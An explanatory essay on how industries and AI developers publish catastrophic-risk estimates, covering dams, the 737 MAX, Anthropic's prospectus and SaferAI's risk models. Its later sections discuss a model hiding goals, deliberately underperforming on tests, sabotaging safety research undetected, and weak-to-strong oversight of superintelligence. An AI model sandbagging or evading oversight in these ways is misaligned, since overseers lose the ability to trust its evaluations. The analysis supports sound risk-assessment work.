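A law requiring every company in an industry to publish similar estimates would reduce the competitive disadvantage of publishing. Lawmakers could also stop victims from using an estimate as evidence in court, which would make companies more willing to be honest. But that would make it harder for victims to prove that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. Under a narrower rule, making an estimate would not count as evidence of negligence, but a company would still be liable if it failed to act on what it learned. This would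 encourage companies to look for risks, though a company that expected to find an expensive problem might still prefer not to look.

### What the Army publishes about its dams

The US Army Corps of Engineers runs more than 700 dams, and its engineers put each one in one of five safety classes, from I, which calls for extraordinary and immediate action, to V, which calls for only normal operation and maintenance. In 2005 the Corps began screening its dams to find the most dangerous ones. The Corps' *Program Activities* says the results helped it plan work on more than 300 dams with moderate to extremely high risks.

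A dam's class reflects both the probability of failure and the harm that would follow, so dams in the same class can pose very different risks to a person living downstream. Suppose one dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and would kill 10 people, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 0.01 lives a year and could be in the same class. But someone who would certainly die if their local dam failed is a hundred times more likely to be killed in a given year if they live below the first dam.

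Classes are also hard to test against later events. If a dam in the middle class fails, the failure doesn't show that the class was wrong, because the class never implied a particular failure rate. But outsiders can check whether the Corps does what the class requires. If it puts a dam in class I and doesn't lower the water or start repairs, they can object without knowing the failure probability.

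After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government restricted most information about the condition of dams and what would happen if they failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (April 2023) reports that in November 2021 the US Army Corps of Engineers lifted its restrictions on data in the National Inventory of Dams, including condition assessments and other risk information. In January 2022 it put maps online for most of its own dams, showing where the water would go if each one failed. Corps commanders can still withhold a map if there are serious security concerns. Some states also keep data out of the inventory, and most other federal agencies don't publish maps for their dams.

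The Corps draws these maps to show the upper limit of the damage, and they don't show how likely a flood is. Someone who lives below a dam can still use one to plan an escape route, as Dutch residents can with their postcode website, and a town can use one to decide where not to build a school.

### Telling only the regulator

The Congressional Research Service describes an argument for giving flood maps only to the emergency officials responsible for responding, because a public map could cause needless alarm or help an attacker choose the dam that would do the most damage. This is a better argument for withholding maps than for withholding probabilities. The yearly chance that a rare storm overwhelms a dam isn't much use to an attacker, though details of a weak foundation might be.

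There is a similar case for letting companies give accident estimates to their regulator in confidence. A company may be more honest if its estimate can't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The regulator's engineers are also less likely than the public to misread the estimate, and they can demand the data behind it. A confidential estimate is clearly better if the company would otherwise make none.

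The MAX is a difficult case for this view. The FAA had already made its own confidential estimate, and keeping it secret didn't stop the agency from assuming, too optimistically, that 99 out of 100 crews would respond in time. A confidential channel also only works if companies have to use it, and Boeing seems not to have told the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction. The FAA had its own reputation to protect too, because it had approved the aircraft.

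A publisher could also keep an estimate secret until the owner has fixed the problem. That may be sensible for a dam with a weakness an attacker could exploit, as long as people downstream get enough warning to protect themselves. With the Boeing 737 MAX, it would have meant waiting until at least July 2019, four months after the second crash.

A regulator could instead publish its estimate, the main assumptions and its decision, and withhold only the details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Independent experts with security clearance could check those details. Under this rule, the FAA could have published its assumption about crews, since knowing how quickly pilots had to react would not have helped anyone attack an aircraft.

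## What AI developers are asked to publish and what they do publish

The FAA's estimate covered one type of aircraft with one known fault. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe usually cover much more, and readers can't always tell how much. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, he meant the risk from AI in general over the next decade, not from Anthropic's next model.

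He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The article compares the risk estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. That warning would be about future aircraft rather than the one the passengers are on, though they might well get off anyway.

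### Three probabilities

People often confuse the chance that anyone's AI causes a catastrophe with the chance that one company's AI or the release of one model does. Suppose companies release 200 powerful models over a decade, and there is a 10% chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe. If the releases are equally dangerous and independent, each has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of causing one, and a company that makes 40 of them has about a 2% chance. If each release instead had a 10% chance, a catastrophe would be more likely than not by the seventh.

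In practice, some releases are more dangerous than others. People who fear extinction mostly fear systems more capable than today's, so a company could believe, without contradiction, that its latest model is very safe and that its industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

A company's estimate of its own risk is ambiguous too. Suppose its models have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk from AI is 10%. Its managers may think that if the company closed, less careful rivals would take its customers and the total risk would rise to 12%. They could then report either that the company has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe or that it lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points. Anthropic prefers the second kind of argument. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company presents its sale of shares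 as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

In 2023, people who work on AI safety discussed asking companies to publish the first two probabilities on their websites. In one suggested template, which used made-up figures, a company's leaders put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of their own AI doing so within five years at around 3%. They also gave figures for AI taking over much of the world and for terrorists using AI. Whenever the company used the word "catastrophe" elsewhere, it would link to this page so that readers knew how many deaths it meant. The person who suggested the template would have accepted very optimistic figures, because critics would then have a clear claim to dispute.

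The template has no figure for the release of a particular model, the decision a company makes several times a year. Its 10% figure also has no end date, so readers can't compare it with the five-year figure of 3%.

A common worry is that a developer that publishes a risk estimate will lose customers to rivals that don't. Some people replied that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already given a figure of 25% without obvious harm to the business. Later events support them. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and a year later investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Amodei was speaking in an interview, not giving an official estimate, and his figure was not about Anthropic's own models. Companies could reduce the commercial risk by publishing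 on the same day, though an agreement to do so might raise antitrust questions.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that companies building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task) should calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it, rather than just state a figure. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hoped that if several companies calculated it in the same way, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

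Tegmark's own figure was 90%. It assumes that people try to control a superintelligence by having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and that simple contests between today's systems show how well this would work. PC Gamer left out both assumptions and reported a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity.

In September 2026 Tegmark made one condition explicit. He told CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if companies can race without any restrictions. A conditional figure like this can be much higher than the overall risk. Suppose the chance of losing control is 90% in an unrestricted race and 10% otherwise. If such a race has an even chance of happening, the overall risk is

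(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 50%.

If governments cut the chance of a race to 10%, the overall risk falls to 18%. A reader who sees only "90%" can't tell that most of the risk depends on a choice people haven't made yet.

The constant is named after Arthur Compton, who supposedly set a limit on the risk that Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, would ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported the limit as "approximately three in one million" in the 1959 magazine article, which is quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

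Later writers have changed the number. PC Gamer and Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* both give one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 in 100,000.

| Account | Compton's limit | Compared with Buck's article |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's 1959 article | 3 in 1 million | the same |
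| Horgan and PC Gamer | 1 in 3 million | 9 times lower |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | 10 times higher |

The highest version is 90 times the lowest, although all three are supposed to be the same remark.

Physicists have denied that any such probability existed. When another scientist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Hans Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts that Buck misunderstood, because Compton had every reason to correct a claim that he had gambled with humanity's future, yet apparently never did. In 1991 Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the physicists' calculations and went on worrying. The most likely explanation is that Compton gave Buck a number that no physicist had calculated.

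The physicists were a little less certain in their written analysis than Bethe was in his letter. They found that a runaway reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. But they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that more research was needed to understand such risks fully.

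The limit may be the most useful part of the Compton story, since Kent wanted people to agree on one before any such experiment. If a company announced a Compton constant of 4% without giving the figure at which it would stop, it could announce 8% the next year and continue.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, which Boston 25 News compares with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing.

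Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate it without enough safeguards. None of the passages quoted in the press coverage gives a probability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

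Companies write prospectuses to warn shareholders about losing money, so a prospectus is a poor place to look for the risk to the public. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that an accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulations that harm Anthropic's business. Someone who invests $10,000 can lose $10,000 whether Anthropic goes bankrupt or humanity dies out, so the difference between these outcomes hardly affects the value of the shares.

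Readers also can't infer much from the length of the list. Companies routinely disclose a long list of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and this one includes the danger of losing key staff as well as the danger to humanity. A probability would matter even to an investor who cared only about money. A 10% chance that a company worth $1 trillion becomes worthless is an expected loss of $100 billion.

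Anthropic says in the filing that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If that happens, the company's ratings of new models will become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

### What a rating of "very low" rests on

When developers release a model, they usually publish a document describing how they tested it and how dangerous they think it is. Many of the ratings describe what the model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is whether a model can give "meaningful" help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A model that passes this threshold but has strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker model with none. A capability rating also doesn't estimate how many people are likely to try to cause harm, or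 how many of them would succeed.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and the company's other models could act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible.

Anthropic based the rating mainly on its moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent, dangerous goals and that the model couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. The report then went through the most plausible routes to a disaster one at a time. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report.

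Suppose that "moderate confidence" means 90%. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But a model with hidden goals might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so one deception could make both claims wrong, just as a shared fault could disable both backup generators. If the second claim is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, the chance that both are wrong is 10% × 50%, or 5%. "Very low" could describe either figure.

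The rating is more useful than a bare number because the reasons are public. An expert who thinks Opus 4 could hide its abilities can see which claim to dispute. Anthropic could improve the rating by saying what probabilities "very low" covers. Britain's National Risk Register already sorts risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks into standard categories of likelihood and impact. If a company said "very low" meant less than 1 in 1,000 a year, a reviewer could agree with all its reasons and still object that they don't support a figure that small.

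### What the law requires

Lawmakers require developers to describe their risk assessments but not to publish a numerical probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring one. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may give the estimates in words such as "unlikely", as a score or in numbers.

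California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. It covers risks that are "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability at which a risk becomes material.

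SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could encourage vague wording, since it would be easier to show in court that "1 in a million" was misleading than that "low" was. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest estimate published with its reasoning should be fairly safe.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Legislators didn't specify what probability would be unreasonable. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

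### Calculating the risk from causes

SaferAI, a research organisation, wants developers to calculate risks much as reactor engineers do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that an analyst must work out the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, and then estimate how likely and severe the harm is. Without these estimates, the scenarios can't help anyone weigh costs against benefits, but estimates made without scenarios leave out too much.

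They suggest that regulators require developers to do this modelling, that independent experts audit it, and that regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance before allowing a release. They leave the limit to policymakers. The audit would be essential because a developer that needs permission to release a model would benefit from a low estimate.

SaferAI has built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of succeeding at every step and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, and then ask experts how much AI would change them. Here is a simplified version with invented figures, for criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom:

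| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 60% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $360 million |

If the regulator's limit were $200 million a year, the developer would have to reduce the risk before release. In the table, extra attempts double the damage, and greater success at the three steps multiplies it by another 1.8. The developer could start with a safeguard that stops criminals from using the AI to launch more attacks, which would bring the total down to $180 million.

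Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for SaferAI's models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a step of an attack with help from an AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty, rather than directly estimating the effect of a particular AI system. The problems came from two collections of hacking tasks. Some experts objected that the test problem had little to do with the step. SaferAI thinks its reliance on these two collections is probably the main limitation of its method.

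Critics also point out that the models treat all the quantities as independent. In the example, more profitable attacks might attract another 50 groups, which would raise the damage to $720 million. Or companies might respond by improving their defences until attackers succeeded no more often than before, which would reduce the damage to $200 million. Neither effect is in the table, although each would change the answer more than a small error in any of the percentages.

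### Behaviour too rare to see in tests

Even for a single step, a developer may need to know how often a model does something it has never done in a test. By the 3/n rule, a million test requests without a dangerous answer show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 330,000. If people send the model a billion requests a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

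The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has looked for ways to estimate much lower rates. One is to test the inputs most likely to cause the behaviour and then correct for how rare they are. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only to requests that contain a certain phrase, and to only 1% of those. If one request in a million contains the phrase, the overall rate is 1 in 100 million. Testers who sent 10,000 ordinary requests would almost certainly see no dangerous answers, but they would see about 100 if every request contained the phrase.

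In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the centre tried this on very small language models, where they could check their estimates by running billions of random inputs. They estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular word or word fragment. The true chances ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Concentrating on inputs likely to produce the target worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both worked better than ordinary random testing.

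Estimating the chance of sabotage is much harder. A program can check instantly whether a model produced a certain word, but people may disagree about whether it sabotaged a research project. The testers also have to know how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the phrase in the example became popular, the rate of dangerous answers would rise without any change in the model.

### Whether engineering methods fit AI

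By engineering standards, AI companies have too little evidence for the claims in their safety frameworks. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each field combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. For example, a reactor designer can build a wall to withstand a stated pressure. AI developers mostly measure what their models can do in a laboratory, which is only an input to a risk estimate, and they have few guarantees.

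Touzet and colleagues also explain why developers can't simply copy the older industries. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, instead of designing its inner workings part by part. Researchers can explain only a little of what results, so they have no known parts whose failure rates they could put into a fault tree, as they could with a pump. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that people can prove to be safe.

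Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with reactors is misleading for another reason. A reactor model combines thousands of parts whose behaviour engineers understand, so it gives them results they couldn't have guessed. A model of cyberattacks multiplies a handful of guesses, and an expert who estimated the total damage directly might do better, because she could allow for new attackers, better defences and anything else the model leaves out. SaferAI accepts part of this argument and is working on a more qualitative approach to the risk of people losing control of AI.

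For cyberattacks, SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario, as happened with the seven teams that assessed the ammonia store. But if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Readers won't see that disagreement if the organisers choose the model that combines them.

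SaferAI would like to ask experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total, but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay them. The comparison would be worth paying for. If the estimates for the steps in the ransom example multiply to $360 million a year, and the same experts put the total at $2 billion when asked directly, either the experts are exaggerating or the model is missing something large.
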